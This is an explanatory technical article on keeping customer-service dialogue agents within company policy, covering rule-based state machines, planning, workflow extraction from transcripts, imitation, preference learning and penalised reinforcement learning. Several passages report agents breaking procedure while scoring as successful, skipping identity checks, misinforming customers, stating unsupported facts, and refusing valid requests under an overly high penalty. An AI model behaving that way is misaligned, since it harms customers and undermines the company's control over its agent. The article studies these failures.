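# Combining hand-written rules and learned behaviour to keep dialogue agents within business constraints

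## What business constraints are and the two ways to build them in

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person over several turns and may act for them through other software. Companies use dialogue agents mainly in customer service, to look up orders, rebook flights, cancel subscriptions and pay refunds. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) classes such programs as task-oriented, meaning that, unlike chatbots for open-ended talk, they have a clearly defined goal and a restricted subject, and should keep conversations short. Newer agents usually run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes the replies and issues tool calls, which are requests to run software such as an order lookup. Some tool calls only read data, while state-changing calls alter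 a record or move money.

A business constraint is a requirement that the company sets on what the agent may say or do, or on the order in which it does things. The written body of these constraints is the company policy. (Researchers also use "dialogue policy" for the function that picks an agent's next action. That is a different thing, and the plainer name for it is action selection.)

### Kinds of constraint

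*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents on short company policies written for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, with a second model playing the customer. The two policies cover most of what companies ask for. Some constraints forbid an action, such as changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. Others require a step. The shop's agent must establish who the customer is by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Policies can also forbid or require statements. The airline's agent must not bring up compensation for a delay until the customer complains and asks for it, while the shop's agent must remind a customer who is exchanging goods to check that the list of items is complete. Limits on scope restrict the agent to one customer per conversation and have it hand over to a human only when a request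 is beyond what it can do.

Rules about the order of steps are less common in shops and airlines than in billing and technical support. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) went through a telecom policy rule by rule and found many ordering rules. For an overdue bill, the agent must send a payment request, take the payment only after the customer accepts it, and check that the bill now counts as paid before saying so. The agent breaks the policy if it takes these steps out of order, even though each step is allowed.

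Kang and colleagues also sorted the rules of all three policies by what a checker would have to look at:

| Policy | Rules | Checkable from the tool call alone | Needs the conversation or a record | Bound to an order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| Retail | 28 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Telecom | 50 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

The figure for retail is zero because the shop's state-changing calls contain little more than ID numbers. The facts that determine whether a call is allowed are in the order record or in what the customer said earlier.

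Constraints can also be combined. In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a single condition, several conditions that must all hold, several conditions of which one is enough, and a chain of conditions that the agent must verify in sequence. At their fictional vehicle-licensing office, applicants must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test to take a driving test, while either a password or a social security number is enough to prove identity.

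Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $50 within 30 days of delivery, after an identity check, and must pass larger refunds to a person. The shop later shortens the window to 14 days. This small policy contains every kind of constraint. Refunding $80 is a forbidden action. The identity check is a required step that must come before the refund. The agent must not tell a customer that the window is 60 days, and large refunds are outside its scope. A checker could read the amount from the refund call, but it would need the order record for the delivery date and the conversation for the identity check.

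### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can cost its company money without accessing an account. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers could still apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page on the same website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at the ordinary fare and applied for the reduction, but staff told him that the airline did not allow retroactive applications. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

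Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

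The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Rivers decided a claim about careless misinformation and did not treat the chatbot's reply as a new term of the contract. Air Canada also gave no information about what kind of chatbot it ran, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. A hand-written script with one wrong line could have led to the same award. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website, describes the ruling as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The award was trivial for an airline, but the potential liability grows with use because a program with a wrong rule can repeat the error to every customer who asks.

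### Written rules and learned behaviour

There are two basic ways to get the refund policy into an agent. The first is knowledge-driven, which means the agent's behaviour follows from explicit rules or documents that people write and can edit. For the shop, that could be one line of code that permits a refund only if the customer has passed the check, the amount is at most 50 and the order arrived at most 30 days ago. It could also be a paragraph of English that a language model reads at the start of each conversation.

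Behaviour is data-driven when it comes from training a model on example conversations or on feedback. The shop would collect transcripts of its staff handling refunds and train a model to predict what the employee said or did next. Nobody writes down the 30-day limit, so the model has to infer it from examples such as refunds on day 12 and refusals on day 45. If few customers wrote in around day 30, the boundary stays vague. If the shop later shortens the window to 14 days, every old transcript of a refund between day 15 and day 30 becomes a bad example. But the transcripts also contain a great deal that no rulebook covers, such as how an experienced employee calms an angry customer.

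The trade-off is familiar in industry. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (LongCat Interaction Team, 2025), a paper from engineers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reports that learned behaviour brings strong business results but is slow to retrain, while written rules give control but need heavy upkeep. The two approaches also overlap. A language model that reads a policy document uses a learned skill to follow a written rule, and it can misread the rule even when the rule is perfectly written.

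### Four properties and how to measure them

Controllability is how reliably a developer can cause or prevent a given behaviour. In ordinary code, the developer can read and test each branch. For a model, the practical test is to change a rule and check whether the behaviour changes, for example by lowering the shop's limit from $50 to $35 and then sending requests for $40. Yao and colleagues ran a cruder test by deleting the policy from the model's input. On the retail tasks, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its good behaviour came from common sense rather than the policy.

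Adherence is how often the agent keeps to the constraints in actual conversations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it as the share of tasks without any violation. They score severity separately, giving the worst violation in each task that has one a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave both numbers out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a catastrophe that happens in 1% of cases.

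An agent's adherence rate means little without its completion rate, because an agent that refuses every refund never makes a forbidden one. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) scores the two separately. In 2,640 trials on tasks with at least one prohibition, agents respected all the prohibitions 91.2% of the time but met every task requirement only 66.8% of the time. Agents can also retrieve a rule without following it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents had to handle a service outage by offering remedies in a fixed order. Three set-ups each retrieved the policy in all 30 of their trials, but the required service-credit step took place in only 20, 14 and 20 of them.

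Update time is the time between a change in a company rule and the agent acting on the new rule. For the shop, a tester can replay a request about an order that arrived 20 days ago. If the change makes the right answer a refusal instead of a refund, the update is complete once the agent refuses consistently, which may be well after someone edits the document. Researchers have built similar tests. In *PolicyBank* (2026), the agent is given a task whose correct answer differs from the written policy, receives feedback, and is then given related tasks to see whether it applies the correction. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) tests models that already have a policy trained into them. The tester states in the prompt that part of the policy has changed and checks which version the model follows.

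A rule change also needs a start date and a scope. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on the procedures of a payments company, where outdated guidance stays accessible beside the current rules. The old guidance is sometimes still right, as when an expired insurance policy covers an incident from before it lapsed. Similarly, if a parcel arrived 20 days before the shop shortened its return window, the customer may have a fair claim to the old 30 days. Somebody has to decide that before any agent can apply the rule correctly.

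Generalisation is acting acceptably in situations that neither the rules nor the training data foresaw. For example, a courier might leave a parcel with a neighbour who keeps it for three weeks, making the delivery date unclear. Such cases have no agreed correct answer, so a tester has to hold some unusual situations back from the developers and ask people to judge what the agent does. A weaker test that takes less effort is to reword familiar requests. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on paraphrased requests by the rate on the originals and cap the result at 1. This detects an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", though it doesn't test how the agent acts in new situations.

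### Right outcome, compliant process

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $40 on day 12 to the customer who placed the order, but skips the identity check. The database ends up as it should, but if the agent skips the check again, it can't tell whether the next person asking for a refund is a thief.

Many tests do not detect this difference. Yao and colleagues score agents with a program that compares the final database with the one correct result and checks the agent's replies for the required information. This is fast and objective, but they concede that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent. Li and colleagues therefore check whether the conditions for each action held, whether the final database is right, and whether every verification came before the action that depends on it. The last check also matters for refusals, since an agent can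 guess correctly that a customer is ineligible without looking anything up.

Zhao and colleagues count a run as successful only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and leaves protected things alone. A run that breaks a rule partway through fails even if it ends in an acceptable state. In their example, an account holds $60 and must never drop below $20. The agent pays a $60 bill, which empties the account, and later refunds bring the balance back above $20. The run still fails because the payment broke the rule.

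The frequency of such hidden violations depends on what one counts. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined the successes of three models on the shop and airline tasks and found that between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model, contained at least one hidden failure of conduct. They used GPT-5 to judge the transcripts, then read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95%. GPT-5 assessed what the agent did separately from what it told the customer about the rules. This separation is needed for cases like Moffatt's, where the chatbot changed no record and the harm came entirely from what it said.

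These percentages probably overstate the rate of serious misconduct. Cao and colleagues also count unanswered questions and misread preferences, and they weigh all failures equally. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. But one frequent type, present in 128 of 140 runs overall, was sending the customer a message and making a tool call at the same time, which the written policy forbids but few customers would mind.

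### Succeeding every time: pass^k

An average success rate hides a further problem, which is whether the agent treats the same request the same way twice. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this: the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits work where a user can discard the failures, which a shop cannot do with a wrong refund.)

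To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k runs, drawn at random from the n, all turn out to be successes. With 3 successes in 4 runs and k = 2, it is 3/6, or 0.5. Simply squaring the observed rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, and that shortcut comes out too high on average.

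If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at every task and the attempts are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.9^4, or about 66%. Real agents usually do better than this because tasks differ in difficulty. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts at the retail tasks. The same calculation gives a pass^4 of about 39%, but the measured pass^4 was 58%, because the model handled some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

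Suppose one agent fails at random on a tenth of all requests, while another always fails on one type of request, which makes up a tenth of the total, and never on the rest. Both average 90%, but pass^4, the chance of handling the same request correctly in all four attempts, is 66% for the first and 90% for the second. The company can identify the requests the second agent fails on and send them to a person, but it can't do this for the first agent, which could fail on any request.

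The metric also depends on how success is defined. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes with no failure of conduct, GPT-5's pass^4 on the retail tasks dropped from 0.58 to 0.24, the highest score among their three models.

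## Dialogue control written by hand

Companies automated customer conversations long before language models could hold them, usually with interactive voice response. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes this as a telephone system that questions callers and directs them according to what they say or which keys they press. Text chatbots later adopted much of this design. It is the purest form of the knowledge-driven approach, because people write the steps the agent can take and ordinary code carries them out. If there is a trained model, it only works out what the customer said.

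### From a message to an action

In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) describe the version of hand-written control that the large chatbot platforms adopted, including Google's Dialogflow, IBM's Watson and the product of their own company, Rasa. A classifier assigns each message an intent, a label from a fixed list of things customers may want, and picks out details such as names, dates and numbers. "I want my money back for order 5512" becomes the intent *request_refund* plus the number 5512.

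A component called the dialogue manager then copies the number into a slot (a named field such as *order_number*) and applies its rules to select an action. It may ask for the value of an empty slot, look something up or send a reply. Replies come from templates with gaps for the details, such as "I have refunded [amount] to your card."

Developers often write the rules as a state machine, which is a set of states, exactly one of them current at any moment, and a list of conditions for moving between them. The shop's refund policy, with its original 30-day window, could look like this:

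| State | What the agent does | Result | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Asks how it can help | Intent is *request_refund* | Identify |
| Identify | Asks for order number and email address, then looks up the order | They match | Check |
| | | No match after two tries | Hand over |
| Check | Reads delivery date and amount from the order record | Over 30 days | Refuse |
| | | Within 30 days, over $50 | Hand over |
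| | | Within 30 days, $50 or less | Confirm |
| Confirm | States the amount and asks for a yes or no | Yes | Refund |
| | | No | End |
| Refund | Issues the refund and sends the confirmation | Success | End |
| | | Software error | Hand over |
| Refuse | Sends the template about the 30-day limit | | End |
| Hand over | Passes the conversation to an employee | | End |

One more rule applies in every state: if the classifier can't place a message, the agent repeats its question once and then hands over.

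The customer with order 5512 has already filled one slot, so in Identify the agent asks only for the email address. The record shows a $40 order that arrived 12 days ago, and the agent pays the refund once the customer says yes in Confirm. Every route to Refund runs through Identify, Check and Confirm, so nobody can get past the identity check by wording a message a certain way. The classifier can still misread a no as a yes. Phone systems reduce that risk by asking a narrower question. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) gives the example "I think you said Austin, is that correct?", after which the system listens only for yes, no and a few command words.

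A plain call flow, in which each arrow stands for one possible answer, becomes unwieldy when customers give several details at once. In Pieraccini and Huerta's flight example, a caller asked for the date may answer with any subset of date, origin, destination and airline. These four slots have 15 non-empty subsets, and the call flow needs an arrow for each. In slot filling, the usual remedy, the developer writes four rules of the form "if the origin is missing, ask for the origin", and the program rechecks them after every message. VoiceXML, the industry's standard language for phone dialogues, has such a procedure built in.

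### Specifying every situation in advance

Pieraccini and Huerta, who worked at the speech company SpeechCycle and at IBM, used the term "VUI (voice user interface) completeness" for the principle behind commercial practice. It requires designers to specify what the application does in every situation that can arise. In their words, "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour." A conversation may end only with the task completed as specified or with a fallback, such as a transfer to an operator. In the refund machine, the rule for messages that the classifier can't place provides the fallback.

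The specification contained a graph of all the dialogue states, along with tables detailing each state, down to the exact wording of the prompts. Once the client had signed it off, developers built the system it described. Early systems implemented this logic in nested if-else statements that became unmanageable as they grew. Later tools kept the graph separate from the program that executes it, so that software could check the graph for unreachable states and loops.

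Researchers had meanwhile turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Typically, the program received a small penalty for each turn, then a large bonus if the conversation succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. The developer defines what a good conversation achieves, and the program learns the steps through training.

Paek (2006), writing from Microsoft Research, explained in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* why developers resisted learned dialogue control. If a client complains that the system did something odd several turns into a call, a developer with hand-written code can find the conditional statement and change it. In a learned system the parts depend on each other, so changing that one action may mean changing the reward, the set of states or the model of how one state leads to another.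 Adding a new variable after launch, such as whether an order was a gift, means relearning the whole behaviour. Small changes to the reward can also alter the system's overall behaviour, yet researchers almost always set it by intuition.

Paek called these views opinions and offered no survey of developers. But he thought writing rules by hand was very difficult and slow, and that reinforcement learning was the best hope of automating it. Paek and Pieraccini's *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008) then set out what academics would need to know about commercial deployment to influence it. According to Liisa Vaht's seminar slides on the paper, they proposed that developers keep control of the overall course of the conversation and use learning for narrower choices, such as how to correct errors or which of several prompts works best.

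The French telecom company Orange combined a hand-designed call flow with learning on its live phone service for landline faults. *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010) describes the service, which took millions of calls a year and booked around 8,000 repair appointments a week. Developers drew the call flow and marked points where it could branch in more than one acceptable way, such as offering the caller a time or asking for one. A learning algorithm chose among the branches based on results. The developers could inspect every branch, and the design tool guaranteed that editing one part of the call flow changed only the corresponding code.

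Even so, fuller automation did not catch on. Orange's *From research to industry* reports that developers of voice applications put robustness, readability and maintainability ahead of performance. They still preferred a simple, suboptimal system, although reinforcement learning had been shown to halve dialogue failures. This is one company's account, but it suggests that better results alone would not have persuaded developers. In 2019 IBM researchers still considered end-to-end learning generally unworkable for business conversations, because companies must be able to verify the agents they deploy.

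### What the refund machine makes easy

The developer can test the refund machine before any customer uses it. About a dozen scripted conversations cover every transition in the table, and a few more test the limits with orders that arrived 30 and 31 days ago or cost $50.00 and $50.01. The developer can rerun the tests after every edit. The machine can also log the reason for each transition, so if a customer complains about a refusal, an employee can look up the entry "Check to Refuse, 34 days since delivery, limit 30". With a language model, by contrast, the log shows the input and output text but not which rule determined the decision.

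When the shop shortens its window from 30 days to 14, a developer changes the number in one line, and the next conversation follows the new rule. This works only if the number is stored in one place. The template in Refuse also includes the 30-day limit, and if the number is stored there separately, the agent will refuse a request on day 20 while telling the customer that the limit is 30 days. Orders that arrived before the change may also need their own branch. Still, the update takes only as long as editing, testing and releasing the change, with no retraining.

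Written procedures also work well for testing newer agents. *Beyond IVR* presents a benchmark that represents company procedures as graphs of the dependencies between steps and tests whether language-model agents follow them.

### How the work grows

The refund policy's three yes/no conditions (identity, delivery date and amount) give eight combinations. Ten such conditions give 2^10, or 1,024, and each additional one doubles the number. A developer rarely needs a rule for each combination, since a failed identity check determines the outcome whatever the other facts are. But someone has to work out which combinations need different treatment, and tests that cover only the common ones will miss mistakes in the rest.

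Rules that are clear individually can also conflict. Suppose the shop gives loyalty members 60 days to return a purchase and later excludes clearance goods from refunds. A member then asks to return a clearance item on day 45. The code will still give an answer, but it may depend only on which rule the developer put first.

Intents have a similar problem. Bocklisch and colleagues report that once a list reaches several hundred intents, people struggle to remember it and reason about it, which makes it harder to label examples and find faults. Adding or redefining an intent can change how the classifier labels other messages, which breaks dialogue rules written for the old labels. Customers' messages also don't always match a single intent, such as "I lost my wallet", which could call for blocking a card, replacing one or both. The classifier usually processes one message at a time, so it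 gives "yes" the same label whatever the question was, and the dialogue manager has to work out what the customer agreed to. These observations come from a company that builds such systems and uses them to introduce its replacement, in which a language model translates messages into commands for hand-written flows. The figure of several hundred is a practitioner's estimate, not a measured threshold.

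Long-run maintenance figures are rare, and the best-known ones come from outside dialogue. The computer maker DEC configured the machines it sold using XCON, an expert system, which is a program that reasons from a large collection of hand-written rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became increasingly difficult to change, and DEC developed a new rule language to make its successor easier to maintain. A returns policy changes less often than a computer maker's catalogue, so a shop should not expect the same rate, but the figures do show that updating a large system is less likely to be a matter of editing one line than updating a small one.

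### Generating the dialogue from a specification

Developers can save work by writing down what each action requires and having software arrange the actions into conversations. Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues built such a system at IBM (*Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, 2019). It uses automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for action sequences that reach a goal.

The designer supplies a set of facts that can be true or false, the facts that hold at the start, the available actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, and the agent may take the action only if all of them are true in the current state. An action also has several possible outcomes, because the designer can't be sure how the customer will respond. For example, when the agent asks for a destination, the customer either names a valid place, no longer wants to travel or says something the system doesn't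 recognise. To keep the problem small enough to solve, the planner records only that the destination is known, while a separate program stores the actual city.

The planner uses these definitions to produce a graph whose nodes are actions and whose edges are outcomes. In the IBM team's car-inspection example, 7 actions and 8 variables gave a dialogue graph with 63 nodes and 272 edges, which a designer would otherwise have drawn by hand.

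For the shop, the action *issue_refund* would have four preconditions: a confirmed identity, a recent enough delivery, an amount of $50 or less and the customer's agreement. The planner can't place a refund ahead of the identity check in any branch, so the designer states the constraint once instead of enforcing it along every path. A reviewer can also read seven action definitions more easily than 272 edges. But if the designer forgets a precondition, it is missing from every branch.

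The planner also assumes fairness, which means roughly that if the agent repeats an action often enough, each of its possible outcomes will occur. Muise and colleagues adopt this assumption with some caveats. A customer who never finds the order number breaks it, so the shop would still want to limit repeated questions.

*D3BA* (2020) extended the method from conversations to business processes and described the saving as exponential, because the resulting agent can be far more complex than its specification. *Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (2020) applied planning to assistants that combine many skills. One example is a rule that the assistant must run an authorisation step before sending sensitive information to a skill.

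Writing the specification remained specialist work, and language models have begun to take that over too. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a model turns a plain-language description into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Other modules repair syntax errors, ambiguities and contradictions, and a conventional planner then solves the problem. The system is for planning in general, not customer service. The translation would be its weak point for business constraints. If the model writes "less than 50" where the company meant "up to 50", the planner will return a valid plan for a rule the company didn't intend.

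### Recovering rules from conversation logs

Many companies have years of transcripts in which employees applied the company's rules, written or not. At NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien tried to turn such transcripts into dialogue flows (*Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations*, 2024). A language model gives each turn a short label, such as "request order progress", and a clustering step merges labels that mean the same thing. The merged labels become the nodes of a graph, and each edge is weighted by how often one label directly followed the other.

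The main flow is then the widest path from the most common opening to the most common ending. The width of a path is the weight of its weakest edge:

width(P) = minimum of w(e) over all edges e in P

The algorithm picks the widest path, which is the one whose smallest weight is largest. It would choose a path with weights 60, 55 and 60 over one with weights 90, 10 and 90. The second has the larger total, but only 10 conversations made its middle step. A further stage looks for digressions, such as when a customer has forgotten the account number.

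In a human evaluation on five tasks, 73% of the steps in the extracted flows matched something in the sample conversations, and the flows covered 66% of the turns. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to write the flows gave 69% and 65%, so using the graph improved the results only slightly. A stricter automatic measure counted how many turns a flow reproduced in the right order. On customer-service conversations, the average was 4.6 out of 11.4. Labelling errors explain some of this shortfall, since the model identified the customer's intent correctly only 70% of the time. Sreedhar and colleagues warn against deploying an extracted flow before a designer or domain expert has carefully inspected it.

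The widest path captures what usually happens, but many business constraints matter only in unusual cases. Suppose 100 customers gave an order number, and 80 got refunds while 20 were refused because their orders had been delivered more than 30 days earlier. The graph records both branches but not the delivery dates, so it omits the 30-day limit.

Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce addressed these missing conditions in *Turning Conversations into Workflows*. Their method selects typical conversations for each intent and has a language model write an exchange between a "Guide" and an "Implementer". The Guide asks what the agent should do in situations such as a system error or a late return, and the Implementer answers from the transcripts. In one case this recovered a return window that depended on membership level, from 30 days for guests to no limit for gold members. A model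 then writes the workflow from the transcripts and the answers.

Choubey and colleagues scored the result by splitting the true workflow into all its possible paths and simulating a customer for each. A path counted as correct if an agent following the extracted workflow reached the right outcome. The questions and answers raised average accuracy by 12.16% over a plain prompt. But transcripts usually cover only some of a company's rules, and employees skip, merge and reorder steps. Choosing typical conversations filters out some of those mistakes but may also remove rare, legitimate exceptions.

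The later *WISE-Flow* (2026) uses tool calls and responses from the company's systems as well as the dialogue text, because failures often don't show in the text alone. It stores the extracted workflows in a searchable library and gives relevant ones to a language-model agent as guidance, rather than compiling them into a state machine. By October 2026, extraction had become a routine step in some pipelines. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a sample prompt that instructs a model to list the ordered steps, the condition for each, the branches and any ambiguous details. The list of ambiguous details is useful to a human reviewer.

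In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do the whole job, from finding the rules to delivering a working agent. The team, from Princeton University and the customer-service company Sierra, broke company policies into single facts and scattered them through handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets, emails and recordings. In some tasks, a simulated client held facts that appeared in no document. The AI systems had to recover the rules and build an agent, which then served simulated customers in tests the systems had not seen. Across 53 tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the tests, against 82.2% for a reference version written by experts.

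Shi and colleagues trace much of that gap to how the AI developers handled the specification. The developers searched the records by keyword instead of reading them and asked the client almost nothing. They also checked their agents with tests they had written themselves, so if they misread a rule, the agent could still pass a test containing the same mistake. Missing rules don't explain the whole gap, because the developers also had to keep within a running budget and sometimes cope with faulty company software.

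## Dialogue behaviour learned from conversations

A person can check rules extracted from old transcripts before any agent uses them. A company can instead train a model directly on the transcripts. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then determine what the agent says and does, and no single weight stores the 30-day limit. How well the agent keeps to the limit depends on the examples and on the training objective, the formula that scores the model's output during training.

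### Imitating human agents

In imitation, developers fine-tune an existing language model, meaning that they train it further on conversations from the company's own field. For each turn by an employee, the model receives the conversation so far, x, and predicts the employee's reply or tool call, y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The cross-entropy loss measures its errors:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

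Here θ stands for the model's weights, y_t is the token at position t in the reply, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. The term p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token the employee produced. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all the transcripts.

This formula doesn't include company policy. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the transcripts, including those of policy violations. Suppose employees skipped the identity check in 50 of the shop's 1,000 logged refunds. A model that fits the logs perfectly and samples its actions will skip the check about 5% of the time. Always choosing the most probable action prevents these skips if they are scattered. But if employees usually skipped the check for regular customers, skipping is the most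 probable action for those customers, and the model will do it nearly every time.

The old transcripts also make the model slow to update. After the shop shortens its return window to 14 days, the model keeps approving refunds requested on day 20, and adding new transcripts to the old ones doesn't fix this quickly. With 900 old approvals and 100 new refusals for similar requests, the model learns to refuse about 10% of the time, unless the input includes the date and the model learns to use it. Someone has to remove or relabel the old examples and retrain the model.

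Employees' habits can also cost a business money without breaking its rules. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that agents trained by imitation learn to concede too early, for example by offering compensation before trying anything cheaper.

An employee's correct reply can still be a bad training example if it relies on information the agent cannot see. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for T-Tech's referral programme. The researchers checked 8,680 factual claims from employees' replies against the documents and records available to the agent, and could fully verify only 74.8%. About half of the rest depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete. A model that imitates these replies learns to state bonuses or deadlines that it has no source for. A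 model trained on replies rewritten to keep only the supported claims met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on filtered conversations produced by GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

### Transcripts that follow written guidelines

Ordinary logs rarely show which rule an employee was applying. The *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (ABCD; Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 10,042 conversations in which paid workers played the customers and agents of an online shop. The agents followed written guidelines that prescribed a sequence of actions for each of 55 kinds of request, such as verifying identity before resetting a password. To play an agent, workers had to pass a 20-question quiz, and only a fifth of the candidates did. Customers didn't know the guidelines, so they sometimes asked for things the shop did not allow.

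The models learned the procedures from the conversations. When predicting a single action, the best model chose the right button and field 93.6% of the time, but got the whole action right, including values such as an account number, only 65.8% of the time. In a harder test, the models had to predict all the remaining steps of a conversation, whether actions, replies or the ending. The best model scored 31.9%, compared with 82.7% for people.

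That gap overstates the models' weakness. Chen and colleagues scored people on whether they succeeded in ordinary conversations, while the models had to pick the employee's exact reply from a list of candidates. The models ranked that reply first only about 22% of the time, though another reply might have worked equally well. On separate multiple-choice decisions, the models did roughly as well as people or better. For example, they identified the customer's request in 90.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for people. The models were also small by current standards, so the scores don't show what a newer one would learn from the same data.

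In a further experiment, hiding the earlier actions cut one model's accuracy at choosing the type of next step from 87.6% to 76.8%, which fits a task where the order of steps matters. In another, using the guidelines to block actions that didn't belong to the predicted request lowered the overall score from 31.3% to 30.6%. When the model misidentified the request, the block also removed the correct action.

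### Learning from preferences

Preference learning uses pairs of replies to the same message, one better than the other. For the shop, x could be a refund request on day 20 under the new rule, with a polite refusal as the preferred reply, y_w, and an approval as the rejected one, y_l. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

L_DPO(θ) = − E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

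π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually one that has already learned by imitation. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all the pairs. β is a positive number, often around 0.1, and larger values make the loss tie the model more closely to the reference.

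In a simplified example where each reply is a single choice, the reference model approves day-20 refunds with probability 0.8 and refuses them with probability 0.1. At the start of training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the probability of approval to 0.3 and raises the probability of refusal to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.56 with β = 0.1.

But the loss also falls, to 0.63, if approval drops to 0.1 and refusal drops to 0.05. Both the right and wrong replies have then become much less likely, and the other 85% of the probability has gone to replies that the pair didn't cover, perhaps including a voucher that no rule allows. A pair also records only that one reply is better, so the model receives the same kind of signal for a forbidden refund as for a clumsy sentence.

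Companies can collect such judgements during normal work. In an earlier T-Tech system, employees accepted or corrected each step the agent suggested, so every correction was paired with a rejected suggestion. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) used this feedback to train a critic, a model that estimates whether a suggested step is right. The agent carries out the steps it is confident about and leaves the rest to an employee. The system automated 45% of sessions, and extending it to a new process took up to two weeks.

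### Rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning for dialogue began with much smaller models. Researchers often described a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The system can't observe directly what the customer wants, so it keeps a probability for each possibility, such as 70% refund and 30% exchange, and updates these after every message. It then learns which action brings the highest expected reward in each situation. With language models, developers usually let the model generate whole replies or conversations and score them. A simple objective with a penalty for violations is

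J(θ) = E[ R(τ) − λ C(τ) ]

where τ is a conversation produced by the model, R(τ) is its reward, C(τ) counts violations or other costs, and λ is the price of each. Training raises J.

The size of the penalty λ determines whether the model learns to follow the rule. Suppose the reward is 1 for a satisfied customer and 0.2 for a customer who receives a correct refusal. If λ is 0.5, a forbidden refund still earns a reward of 0.5, so the model learns to grant it. Refusing is better only when λ exceeds 0.8. If λ is very high, the model may refuse valid requests whenever it is unsure of the delivery date.

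Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan adjust λ automatically. They set a limit δ on the average cost, such as how often the agent offers compensation, and maximise the reward subject to that limit. The training program raises λ while the average is above δ and lowers it when the average falls below. This suits a compensation budget, where one generous payment can offset several refusals, but is a poor fit for an identity check, which the agent must never skip.

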